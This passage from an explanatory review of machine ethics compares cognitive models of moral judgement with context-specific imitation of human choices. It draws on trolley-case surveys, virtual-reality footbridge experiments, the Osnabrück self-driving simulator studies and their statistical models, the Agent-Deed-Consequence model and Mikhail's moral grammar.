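# Cognitive models of moral judgement and context-specific imitation of human choices in machine ethics

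## What the two approaches claim, and why context matters in moral judgement

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take right and wrong into account when making decisions. A self-driving car that can no longer brake in time may have to hit one of two people, and hospital software may have to rank patients waiting for a kidney. Engineers who want such a machine to decide roughly as people do need to know how people make moral judgements. This is difficult because those judgements change with the details of a case, how it is presented, and how long people have to think.

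Some researchers build cognitive models, which are computational models that aim to represent both the mental steps by which a person reaches a judgement and the judgement itself. A full cognitive model would cover moral judgement across contexts, but nobody has built one. Other researchers use context-specific imitation. They fit a model to the decisions people make in one kind of situation and use it only in that kind of situation, without making claims about mental processes. Context here includes the facts of the case, how it is presented, and its domain, such as driving or medicine.

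### The argument for imitation, and the case against it

A group at Osnabrück University put the case for imitation in an article about a driving simulator. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People's moral judgements and behaviour depend heavily on context, and no moral intuition holds regardless of it.
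2. Nobody yet understands the underlying mental processes well enough to build a comprehensive model of them.
3. A machine that makes ethical decisions should decide in line with people.
4. A simple model can approximate human decisions well if it covers only a small, specific set of situations.
5. Therefore a machine's ethics in a given context should rest on "human decisions made in the same context".

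The article's only moral premise is that machines should decide in line with people, which it states as a criterion without much argument. Its claim that process models are missing is empirical and describes the state of the science in 2017, so a good enough cognitive model would remove the reason for settling for imitation.

Someone who favours cognitive models can accept that judgement depends on context and draw the opposite conclusion, that only a model of the processes behind moral judgement can guide decisions in new cases. If details matter so much, the next situation will differ from the ones in the data, and past choices cannot show the effect of a detail that never varied among them. Suppose a modeller has fitted numbers to choices between hitting a man in one lane and a dog in the other. If the man has now stepped out against a red light, the modeller cannot tell from those numbers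 whether his carelessness counts. A modeller who knew what people look for, and which considerations override which, could work out an answer.

In partial defence of imitation, Sütfeld and colleagues point out that a statistical model can include extra factors, such as the probability of injury, and that a designer can test a few ages and interpolate between them. This handles new values of a measured factor, but not a new factor. A cognitive model built on a mistaken theory, however, would carry the mistake into every new case, and a theory too vague to give definite predictions is no use to an engineer. The comparison between the two approaches therefore depends a good deal on transfer, meaning how well a model fitted in one context predicts judgements in another.

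Imitation also needs more theory than its defenders admit. No two collisions are exactly alike, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same context, and that decision amounts to a small theory of what affects people's judgement.

### The trolley cases

The standard evidence that moral judgement depends on context comes from two thought experiments that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch case (often called "the trolley problem"), a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track next to a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. The number of deaths is the same in both cases. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one for five utilitarian, because it minimises total harm,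 and the refusal deontological, because it follows a rule against killing, whatever the result.

The cases differ in two ways. The man on the footbridge dies as the means of saving the five, while the worker on the side track dies as a side effect. Pushing the man also takes personal force. A third version, the loop, helps to separate these two factors. The bystander diverts the trolley onto a track where one worker's body will stop it, so the worker dies as a means of saving the five, but the bystander uses no personal force.

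Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented all three versions to 70,000 website visitors. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. The earlier and smaller Many Labs 2 project, which Awad and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern less consistently, with a significant preference for the loop over the footbridge in 16 of 19 countries and for the switch over the loop in 11. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, reports that Bago and colleagues found the switch more acceptable than the footbridge in all 45 countries they studied.

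The acceptance rates are much less certain than their order. About half of this very large sample would push in the footbridge case, although it is usually described as one where most people refuse. The sample may partly explain this, since people chose to visit the site and an estimated third of them were young, college-educated men. Attitudes may also have changed. Awad and colleagues cite data in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen for decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

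Endorsement of sacrifice also differs between countries. Participants in China and Japan endorsed it much less often than participants in the United States. Endorsement was higher where people can easily form new relationships (a correlation of 0.67 in the switch case and 0.64 in the footbridge case). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse sacrifice look less trustworthy, and that looking untrustworthy does them more harm where friends are hard to replace.

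They also infer from the shared order that basic cognitive processes, rather than cultural norms, produce it. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 article, objects that they give no evidence for this inference. The objection seems right, since a norm shared by many cultures would produce the same order. Still, anyone modelling mental processes would hope to find a regularity this wide. Anyone building a machine to imitate human choices has to worry more about the levels, because the machine's behaviour will depend on whose choices it copies.

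### Two theories of the difference

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues use a dual-process theory to explain why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently. In this theory, a fast, emotional system reacts against breaking rules such as the one against killing, while a slow, controlled system compares results. Pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction, which the controlled system would have to override before a person could approve. Pulling a lever sets off a weaker reaction, so the comparison of five deaths with one tends to decide the judgement.

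If that is how moral judgement works, hurrying people should produce fewer utilitarian answers in the emotionally harder cases. Suter and Hertwig found this when they gave some participants eight seconds to answer and made others deliberate for three minutes. Later results are less consistent. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) note in *How does the method change what we measure?* that time limits have changed moral judgements in some experiments and not in others.

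Fiery Cushman, another psychologist, accepts that two processes compete but rejects the split between emotion and reason, because each process must involve both. He borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. One process attaches values to actions based on how well or badly they turned out in the past, without working out what will happen this time. The other attaches values to outcomes. It uses a model of the world to predict what each action will lead to, then values the action by that outcome.

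In both the switch and footbridge cases, the forecast is that acting will lead to a better outcome than not acting. The stored value of pulling a lever doesn't count against acting, because pulling levers has seldom led to anything bad. But pushing people has often led to bad results, so its stored value counts against acting on the footbridge.

Both theories explain why the footbridge case should get fewer votes than the switch case. But because they are verbal theories, they predict only the direction of the difference, and nobody could have used them to calculate the 81% or 51% beforehand. In their 2017 article, Sütfeld and colleagues add that other researchers trace moral judgement to a set of five moral concerns, or to particular moral emotions, and that these proposals make no definite predictions about trolley cases. They take this as a sign that a comprehensive theory is still far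 off.

### Reading about the footbridge and standing on it

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) looked for a case in which the two theories disagree. If Greene's theory extends from judgement to action, people on a virtual footbridge should choose to push about as rarely as people who read the story. After an earlier virtual-reality experiment, Patil and colleagues had proposed a reading of Cushman's account that allows people on the virtual footbridge to push more often, because someone who sees five workers about to die may give the outcome more weight than the act.

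Forty students took part. Half read the footbridge case among nine other dilemmas, and had ten seconds to say whether pushing was morally acceptable and another ten to say whether they would do it. The other half wore a headset and stood on a virtual bridge with a large man in front of them. They heard the trolley and the workers' shouts, and had ten seconds to push the man with a joystick or do nothing. Of the 20 readers, four (20%) judged pushing acceptable and two (10%) said they would do it. Of the 20 people in virtual reality, 14 (70%) pushed. When the experimenters repeated the study with 60 members of the public, 10% of the readers said they would push and 63.3% of the virtual reality group pushed.

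They also had another group of readers answer with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. The recorded voice that told people in headsets they could save the workers by pushing the large person is harder to dismiss. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) relays the philosopher Erick Ramirez's objection that the voice made the scene less believable and that the idea of pushing came from outside the scene.

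Pucci and Gagliardi reviewed 29 papers on moral dilemmas in virtual reality, several of which repeat the footbridge comparison.

| Footbridge comparison | Endorsed pushing in text | Pushed in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, students | 10% would push, 20% judged it acceptable | 70% |
| 2016, general public | 10% | 63.3% |
| 2017, robotic handle that simulates force | 41% | 54% |
| 2019, placebo group in a study of alcohol | 25% | 75% |
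| 2021, text against headset | 30.8% | 43% |
| 2023, pushing movement | 18.2% | 52.6% |

In every row, more people push in virtual reality than endorse pushing in text. The gap ranges from about 12 to 60 percentage points. The 12-point gap, from the 2021 experiment with 107 people, could easily be due to chance. The largest gap, "from 10% to 70%", comes from a study with 20 people in each group.

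The evidence for the favoured explanation is also weak. If people push because they can see the five victims, hiding the victims should reduce the effect. But in the first experiment of *Simulating Moral Actions*, the 2017 follow-up by Francis and others, participants could not see the victims, and more than half still chose the sacrifice. In the 2023 work that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, the experimenters made the deaths more conspicuous and found no significant change. The explanation also has a logical problem, because Cushman's stored dislike of pushing should, if anything, be stronger in someone who makes the movement than in someone who reads about it.

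Physical signs of emotion do not consistently support Greene's theory either. More aroused participants made fewer utilitarian choices in one virtual switch experiment but more in another. Francis and colleagues found that heart rate did not predict who pushed, although they measured it over a period that included watching the result. All this supports the claim that process models were not yet possible in 2017, since eight years later psychologists still disagree about why even the well-known rate of utilitarian choices changes.

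There is less support for the claim that judgement depends heavily on context, at least for cars. In 2019 Sütfeld and colleagues compared written traffic dilemmas with the same dilemmas in rendered scenes, on a screen and in a headset, using 85 participants in one study and 93 in another. Across all conditions people spared children in about 90% of cases and the elderly in about 10%. Presentation changed little, though people valued the elderly somewhat more in the rendered scenes. But the preference for the young over the old shrank under severe time pressure, when people had between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds to respond.

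The group suggests that philosophers design footbridge-type cases to set moral intuitions against each other, while traffic dilemmas mostly call for a comparison of victims. This is plausible, but it also means that the Osnabrück argument depends on a sensitivity to presentation that turned out to be small in traffic dilemmas, the domain the argument was made for.

### Which context should a machine match?

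"Context" has meant three different things so far, and how reasonable the demand to match it seems depends on the meaning.

Context sometimes means the facts of the case. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) tested 46 dilemmas and confirmed that people respond to personal force, to who benefits, to whether the victim would have died anyway, and to whether the harm is intended. A machine that ignored these facts would miss what people consider morally relevant.

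Presentation is different, because hardly anyone would argue that pushing a man becomes more acceptable when the person deciding wears a headset. When rates change with presentation, at least one of the measurements is a poor guide to people's considered view. Matching the presentation to the real situation may better predict what people would do there, but it gives no reason to think they would be right.

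The third sense is the domain. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, took a trolley problem in which judgements depended on the role of the person acting, and moved its structure to a more familiar setting. In their hypothetical scenarios, the role had the opposite effect. This is the most direct evidence here for the worry that motivates imitation, that a pattern found in one domain may mislead in another.

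Even researchers who want machines to imitate human moral choices do not want a complete match. Real drivers in an emergency have a second or less to decide. Sütfeld and colleagues found in 2017 that people decide less consistently under such time pressure, and concluded that algorithms can then be preferable to people. They want algorithms to imitate the choices people make when they see the road and the victims from the driver's seat, but without the effects of panic.

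A modeller must also choose between imitating judgement and imitating behaviour. What people call acceptable, what they say they would do, and what they do can be measured separately. In the footbridge experiments, the first two barely differed, but both differed greatly from what people did in virtual reality. Navarrete and colleagues, who ran an early virtual trolley experiment, warned that simulated actions lack the legal, physical and emotional consequences of real ones. The Osnabrück group chose to imitate behaviour in a simulator. A designer who thinks people often fail to live up to their own standards might prefer to imitate their judgements.

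### The pairwise-choice formula

Much context-specific imitation uses a pairwise-choice model, which gives each option a score and derives the probability of choosing one option over another from the difference. Writing v_A and v_B for the scores of options A and B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. It rises to about 73% if A scores one unit more than B, 88% if A scores two units more, and 95% if A scores three units more. Because only the difference counts, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, or as a form of logistic regression.

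The formula needs only 18 scores to cover the 153 possible pairs of 18 options, because each option keeps the same score in every comparison. If A leads B by one unit and B leads C by one unit, A must lead C by two, so the modeller can predict the choice between A and C without having observed it. The formula assumes that preferences never run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

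In a value-of-life model, each possible victim has a single number, and the victim with the higher number tends to be spared. In the trolley cases, inverting the formula converts the 81% for the switch case into a lead of about 1.45 units for sacrificing the one person, and the 51% for the footbridge case into a lead of 0.04. Both cases set five lives against one, so a model that scores only the victims must give the same lead in both and will be wrong about at least one. Presentation can also shift the lead while the victims stay the same. The change from 10% to 70% in the first experiment of Francis and colleagues is a shift of about three units.

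A modeller can fix this by adding a term for personal force, or by fitting separate scores for text and headset. The model then matches the data, but the modeller has learned only the size of the correction and will have to measure again when the next unexpected feature appears.

### Predicting, explaining, justifying

The formula does not describe mental steps. It may predict choices very well even if people never assign numbers to lives, so a high rate of agreement is not evidence of process fidelity, the degree to which a model reaches its output by the steps a person uses. Greene's and Cushman's theories, by contrast, offer an explanation but no precise prediction. Neither a perfect prediction nor a true explanation of what people choose would justify the choice. An engineer who infers "the car should do this" from "people do this" needs the moral premise that machines should decide in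 line with people.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling criticised that premise in a published commentary. According to Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, he held that they were committed to letting human snap judgements decide what is right in a collision, even though critical thinking breaks down under such pressure. He recommended using one of the best moral theories instead, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that right acts follow principles people could agree on).

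Sütfeld and colleagues answered that choices made with four seconds to decide were too consistent to look like a breakdown. They added that philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and that the theories have their own problems. For example, a utilitarian car might steer towards a cyclist wearing a helmet because she is more likely to survive. The argument about theories is stronger than the one about consistency. Consistency shows that people were not choosing at random, but it does not rule out a prejudice shared by the whole population.

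In the reply, the group also denies wanting cars to copy human behaviour unreflectively. It says observed choices should supply starting values for a model, help to decide cases where moral theories conflict, and show where a theory clashes with what a society believes. Designers could then change these values, or remove a factor altogether, to satisfy the law or a moral theory. This claim is weaker than the 2017 conclusion and easier to defend. If designers may remove a preference that people plainly have, such as one for sparing women over men, human choices no longer settle which preferences the machine should keep.

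## The driving simulator study: predicting choices within one context

The Osnabrück group tested its proposal in a driving simulator. Sütfeld and colleagues recruited 105 people, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference, and put each in the driver's seat of a virtual car. A headset showed them a suburban road with a wall of fog ahead. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants chose which to hit by using the arrow keys to change lanes until about 15 metres before impact. They could not brake or stop between the lanes, so every trial ended in a choice. The scene froze and faded to black just before the collision.

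The 17 obstacles included inanimate objects, animals, people and groups. In some trials one lane was empty, which let the researchers estimate how often people pressed the wrong key. Counting the empty lane as an eighteenth option gives 153 possible pairs. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. Long sessions in a headset make people feel sick, so the researchers kept sessions short and pooled everyone's choices. After exclusions, 909 trials remained for each time limit, or about six for every pair.

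### Three models of the same choices

The group fitted three models to these choices. All of them use the pairwise-choice formula, with one extra term for any general preference for the left or right lane and another for the lane the car started in. They differ in what receives a number:

- The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 pairs, which makes 155 parameters with the two lane terms.
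- The obstacle model has one score for each of the 18 options, so it has 20 parameters. This is the value-of-life model.
- The cluster model has one score for each of five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, single humans, groups), so it has seven parameters.

The pairing model can represent preferences that run in a circle. When people had four seconds to decide, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. The obstacle model cannot represent such circles. If people's choices contained many of them, the pairing model should predict those choices better than the obstacle model.

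The group compared the models in two ways. For accuracy, it used cross-validation: it split the trials into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them, predicted the choices in the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. It also calculated the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which weighs how well a model fits against how many parameters it needs:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

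Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of trials, and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the choices people made. A lower score is better. With 909 trials, each parameter adds about 6.8 points, so adding a parameter lowers the score only if it improves the fit by more than that.

| Model | Parameters | BIC, 4 seconds | Accuracy, 4 seconds | BIC, 1 second | Accuracy, 1 second |
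|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 1,349 | 89.3% | 1,564 | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 557 | 91.6% | 771 | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 497 | 91.2% | 691 | 80.5% |
| Cluster without lane terms | 5 | 500 | 86.4% | 679 | 82.3% |

Of the three models with lane terms, the pairing model did worst on both measures, because it had only about six trials for estimating each pair. Roughly 1,056 of its 1,349 points are the penalty for its parameters. Without the penalties, its 135 extra parameters improve on the obstacle model's fit by about 127 points. Since 135 useless parameters would be expected to improve the fit by about 135 points by chance, the data are no evidence for the circles, and one number per obstacle was enough, as the group had predicted.

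The group also predicted that differences within a category, such as a child's age, would matter, but the cluster model matched the obstacle model's accuracy with 13 fewer parameters and had a better BIC. There is weak evidence for such differences in the four-second data, where the 13 extra parameters improve the fit by about 29 points, compared with about 13 expected by chance. But that improvement is far smaller than the 89-point BIC penalty for adding them, and the evidence disappears when participants have only one second to decide.

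### What the scores predict, and a miss

With four seconds to decide, the boy scored 2.76 and the man 2.12. The boy's lead is 0.64, and putting this into the formula gives

P(spare the boy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.64)) ≈ 65.5%

An engineer could use this probability in two ways. The car could copy it and hit the boy in about a third of such collisions, as the participants collectively would, or it could always spare the one with the higher score and never hit him. In their 2018 reply to Keeling, Sütfeld and colleagues call probabilistic systems unavoidable because real situations combine many factors, each present to some degree. They leave open whether the car itself should choose by chance.

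The woman scored 1.79, slightly less than the man. The model therefore predicted a 41.8% chance that participants would sacrifice the man when choosing between the two, but they sacrificed him in four of the five direct comparisons.

With only five trials, four or more sacrifices would happen about one time in ten even if the model's 41.8% were correct. But later evidence suggests that the model's order was wrong. In Sütfeld and colleagues' 2019 studies, participants spared women in about 60% of cases, and a preference for women appeared in both samples.

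The mistake is understandable because each obstacle appeared in about 100 trials per time limit, and only five of the man's were against the woman. His score depended mostly on how people treated him when the alternative was an object, an animal or a group, and a few wrong key presses in those trials could move his score above or below hers. Getting 153 comparisons from 18 scores carries this risk because the easy comparisons largely determine the scores, which the modeller then uses to settle the hard ones.

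### What 91% accuracy means

Many of the choices were easy to predict, so a figure above 90% is weak evidence that the model captured people's moral preferences in detail. One pair in nine included the empty lane, and many others set a person against an object or an animal. The cluster model reached 91.2% even though it gives a boy and a man the same score and so cannot predict which of them people would spare.

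When both obstacles were in the same category, the cluster model's predictions depended on the lanes. Participants were somewhat reluctant to leave their starting lane. The fitted term for this was 0.47, which means they stayed in their lane about 62% of the time when the two obstacles were equally valued. Dropping both lane terms cut the model's accuracy by 4.8 points, nearly all of it due to the starting lane. Giving each obstacle its own score added 0.4 points, so within a category, the car's position was more useful than the victims' identity for predicting who would get hit.

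The exclusions also favoured the model slightly. Besides one person who misunderstood the task, the group removed three participants because their choices went against the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. These three may have misunderstood the task too. But removing people for this reason makes the model look better, and a car will also drive among people whose choices differ from the model's predictions. The objection is mostly one of principle, since including the three would lower the model's score by only one to three percentage points.

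The test gives limited evidence about transfer, because cross-validation used new trials with the same 18 options on the same road as the trials used for fitting. The 91% is therefore evidence that a value-of-life model can summarise choices within one simulator. The group says that the study "does not provide a fleshed-out model for implementation in self-driving cars". It used a single 3D figure for each kind of obstacle, so the score for a boy, for example, might reflect that figure's appearance. The group would also want a larger, balanced sample before treating the scores as representative of a society.

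### The same-context problem

The article's premise is that moral decisions depend on context, although the press release presented the study as a challenge to that belief. The experiment could not have refuted the belief, because doing so would require fitting a model in one setting and testing it in a different one.

To handle context-dependence, the article proposes basing a machine's ethics on human decisions made in the same context. Keeling read this as a commitment to particularism, the view that no set of principles determines the right act in every situation, and objected that facts about people's intuitions do not establish particularism. Sütfeld and colleagues replied that their point was about measurement, and that to learn people's intuitions in a real situation, researchers should match the experiment to that situation.

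This answers the charge of particularism, but someone must still decide which situations count as the same context. Call this the same-context problem.

In the 2017 study, participants drove the same virtual car towards the same obstacles, once with four seconds to decide and once with one. Cutting the time halved the range of the obstacles' fitted scores, and a statistical test favoured a separate set of scores for each time limit over a shared set (p = 0.037). If the difference between two obstacles' scores halves from two units to one, the chance of sparing the higher-scoring obstacle falls from 88% to 73%.

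Taken literally, "the same context" favours giving the car the scores from hurried choices. The group prefers those from calmer choices, which is sensible if hurry only adds slips. The empty-lane trials support that reading. Participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of these trials with four seconds to decide and in 12% with one second, although they presumably still preferred to avoid it. In the formula's units, the empty lane's lead fell from about 3.5 to 2.0, a drop of nearly half. Slips alone could therefore account for much of the change in the scores, but the group says it cannot tell from its data whether they do.

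The effect of the starting lane is harder to interpret. Participants were reluctant to switch lanes only when they had four seconds to decide. The group suggests that they may have been trying to reduce their guilt by not interfering, though dual-process theories would predict the opposite for people with more time. An imitator should copy this reluctance if it is a moral preference, as the group's explanation implies, but not if people simply tend to stay where they are. The choices look the same either way, so the modeller has to judge why people made them, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

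### Testing the differences one at a time

The best reply is that researchers don't need a theory of moral judgement to find out which differences matter. They can change one feature, hold the others fixed, and see whether people's choices change. Sütfeld and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for time pressure and for how abstract and immersive the presentation is. If a feature makes no difference, two situations that differ only in that feature can count as the same context. Otherwise, the modeller can add a term for it.

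They carried out this programme in their 2019 comparison of virtual reality and text, where presentation changed little except the value participants placed on the elderly. The comparison also gave them some reassurance about the four-second limit, because participants with unlimited time still made between 72% and 82% of their choices within the virtual reality group's time limits.

The comparison supports the claim that the methods measure similar things, but less firmly than its conclusion suggests. Sütfeld and colleagues ruled out a large effect of the headset on the preference for women. Their results for the age preferences and the reluctance to switch lanes were inconclusive, so the headset may still affect these.

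The researchers could not fully explain the difference they found between the text and the rendered scenes. Age may weigh more in a text because "elderly" is the main thing the reader knows about a person. But some participants said they took longer to tell the elderly figures from the adults in the rendered scenes, so they may have seen the elderly figures as younger. A designer should trust the rendered scenes if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, the designer should trust the text or use figures whose ages are easier to recognise.

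Testing one feature at a time also assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. If so, ten tests are enough for ten yes-or-no features, but if the features interact freely, there are 1,024 combinations to test. Time pressure interacts with age, since people's preference for the young over the old was weaker when they were hurried.

### Groups, pavements and a cliff

The 2017 study left out some of the features people argue about most, such as the driver's own life and whether a pedestrian was on the pavement or had stepped into the road. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) added these features to a new experiment at Osnabrück. They used the choices of 189 people, some recruited at a city hall and a vehicle inspection centre. Participants again had four seconds to pick a lane.

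*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) also reports on 189 people. Its raw counts for choices between one person and a group give exactly the 95.4% that Bergmann and colleagues report, so the two articles seem to describe the same experiment, and their agreement is not a replication.

The 95.4% figure is the share of trials in which participants hit one person to save two, four or six. Participants also tended to spare the younger person. About 90% spared a child over an adult or an elderly man, and 72% spared an adult over an elderly man. The experimenters included a kneeling man to check that participants were not just sparing smaller figures. Participants spared him over a standing man 62% of the time, perhaps because a car is more likely to hit a kneeling man's head, but 79% spared a child over him.

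These results can be used to test whether the 2017 scores transfer to this experiment, which neither article does. The 2017 scores predict that 65.5% of people will spare a boy over a man. In this experiment, from the same university with the same time limit, about 90% spared the child, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 units instead of 0.64. The scores therefore did not carry over to a closely related simulator, perhaps because the 2017 score was badly measured, or because differences in the figures, the car's speed or the mix of trials changed people's choices. In 2017 the group had speculated that age might matter less in behaviour than in surveys, but its later data suggest the opposite.

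The results are also somewhat inconsistent with the assumption that each victim has a single value. The child's value is 2.2 units higher than the adult's, and the adult's is about 0.9 units higher than the elderly man's. The child's value should therefore be 3.1 units higher than the elderly man's. The formula then predicts that 96% of people would spare the child over the elderly man, but about 90% did. From the other percentages, it predicts that 81% would spare the kneeling man over the elderly man, but only 67% did.

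A likely reason is that the formula describes an average person. If some people care greatly about age and others ignore it, the formula no longer holds for their pooled choices. For example, if 18% of participants ignored age and chose at random, at most 91% of all participants would spare the child, even if all the others did. The 2019 study estimated separate values for each participant and found that people differed widely in how much age mattered to them.

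Pooling participants' choices causes more trouble in the self-sacrifice trials. On a mountain road, participants could drive into a group or off a cliff. The share who chose the cliff rose from 52% when it saved two people to about 70% when it saved five or more. Faulhaber and colleagues estimated a switch point, the group size above which people sacrifice themselves. The one that best fitted the whole sample was between four and five. But Bergmann and colleagues found that only 3.7% of participants switched there. Another 39% always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, about 13% switched at some other group size, and 24% fitted none of these patterns. A car that protected its passenger against four people but sacrificed the passenger for five would therefore follow a rule that fits the pooled data but very few of the participants.

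It is also doubtful that participants were weighing lives. The car travelled at 36 km/h, and some of them said afterwards that this was too slow to kill anybody. One explained that he had driven into the group to stop the car, risking injuries to them instead of his own death. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but here too the perceived risk of injury affected how often they did so. A model that uses a single value of life leaves out injury risk unless the modeller adds a term for it.

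The pavement mattered less than the experimenters expected. When one person stood on the pavement and two in the road, 85% of participants swerved onto the pavement. When both lanes were on the road, 96% hit one person to save two. The experimenters call this effect small, which is true in percentage points, but in the formula's units the larger group's lead falls from about 3.3 to 1.7. If standing on the pavement is worth 1.5 units, about 82% of people should spare the person on the pavement when there is one adult in each place, but the experiment did not test this. The figures in the road stood still and gave no sign of carelessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would protect a bystander from someone else's recklessness.

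Some driving experiments differ by much more than this. In one study that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 82% of self-driving car passengers sacrificed themselves, while in another, with only 15 people, nobody did. In a third, 32 drivers had two seconds to decide in poor visibility. Of those who had to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, only 43% spared the five. Even when the alternative was to hit nobody, only 62.5% spared them. The drivers who hit five people when they could have hit nobody probably did not see the other option in time, since they evidently still valued five lives.

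*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people's views on what an autonomous vehicle should do depended strongly on whether they imagined themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. A designer who puts every participant in the driver's seat has therefore already chosen whose preferences the car will follow. Matching the context cannot justify that choice, because a real collision involves all these points of view at once.

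### Everyday driving and the Agent-Deed-Consequence model

Predicting choices within one context requires a theory of which differences matter. One such theory is the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which Dubljević and Racine proposed in 2014. It holds that people judge an act by combining their evaluations of three things: the character and intentions of the person acting, whether the act follows the relevant rules, and its consequences. A positive evaluation of any of these should make the judgement more favourable. The model does not specify how much each one counts, so by itself it can predict which way a judgement will shift but not by how much.

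Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, tested the model on ordinary traffic situations, where deaths are unlikely. In one of their stories, a parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. Participants rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

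In the first study, 457 professional ethicists each judged two such stories, either as text or as short computer-generated videos. The table gives the average ratings.

| Feature of the story | Text: good version | Text: bad version | Video: good version | Video: bad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | 5.01 | 3.95 | 5.97 | 2.25 |
| Following traffic rules | 3.79 | 5.17 | 4.94 | 3.28 |
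| Outcome | 5.47 | 3.50 | 4.18 | 4.05 |

Character affected judgements in both formats, but much more in the videos. The outcome mattered in the stories but hardly at all in the videos. Ethicists who watched the videos preferred drivers who obeyed the traffic rules, while those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke them. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out when averaged, so pooled data would have suggested that ethicists don't care about traffic rules.

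Cecchini and colleagues did not expect the reversal. An earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample of philosophers had supported the model on all three features. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have treated the infractions as minor or imagined circumstances that excused them. It would be rash to rely much on the result until someone replicates it, but the effect is large. In 2019 the Osnabrück group found that presentation made little difference when people chose whom to hit. Since presentation reversed a preference in this study, which is in the same domain, that reassuring result should not be assumed to generalise.

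The second study used a room with a 360-degree screen and 146 students, each of whom judged 15 scenes. All three features now had effects in the predicted direction. On the students' personal ratings, good character added 3.3 points, rule-following 0.9 and a good outcome 0.7. The researchers take this as encouraging evidence that the model does better as the setting becomes more realistic. They may be right, but the students also saw several versions of each story, which makes changes easier to notice, and none of them read the stories as text. Comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of realism from the effects of these other differences.

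Strong portrayals of bad character may also have inflated the character effect, as Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge. The bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards a stray dog. Participants were told to consider the whole story before rating how acceptable "what the man did in the situation" was, so some may have been condemning the abuse rather than the driving. The researchers propose milder portrayals, such as differences in driving style.

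Suppose a carmaker wanted its cars to match what ethicists find acceptable at a yellow light. Its cars would tend to speed up if it collected the ethicists' judgements from written stories, and to stop if it collected them from videos of the same stories. This example is hypothetical, since these studies asked people to judge other drivers, not to drive, and no carmaker would program a car directly from them.

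## Trolley cases: models that represent intention and cause

A value-of-life model needs a measured correction to tell the switch case from the footbridge case. Three research groups have instead tried to calculate the difference by representing what causes each outcome and what the person acting is trying to achieve.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks people judge trolley cases much as a lawyer would, but without being aware of the rules they use. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he borrows a comparison with language from Noam Chomsky. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail suggests that people recognise a wrongful act in a similar way.

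The input is a description of what somebody did. The analysis then goes roughly like this:

1. Put the events in order and work out which caused which.
2. Mark the effects as good or bad.
3. Work out what the agent was aiming at. Unless something in the story suggests malice, assume it was the good effect. Whatever the agent brought about in order to get there is a means, and anything else that followed is a side effect.
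4. Check the result against two legal rules.

The first three steps produce a tree whose trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement, through the means, to the goal, with side effects as branches.

One rule prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented to it. The other, the principle of double effect, allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if the agent doesn't intend that effect, the good outweighs it, and no better option exists. In the footbridge case, the collision with the man is on the trunk because it is how the agent stops the trolley, so pushing him is intentional battery. In the switch case, the collision with the one worker is on a branch, and double effect permits throwing the switch.

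Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give an everyday example of the same distinction. Someone raises a hand and hits a person who has just got up from her chair. People may blame the hand-raiser more if he meant to hit her than if he meant to answer a question, although the arm moves the same way in both cases.

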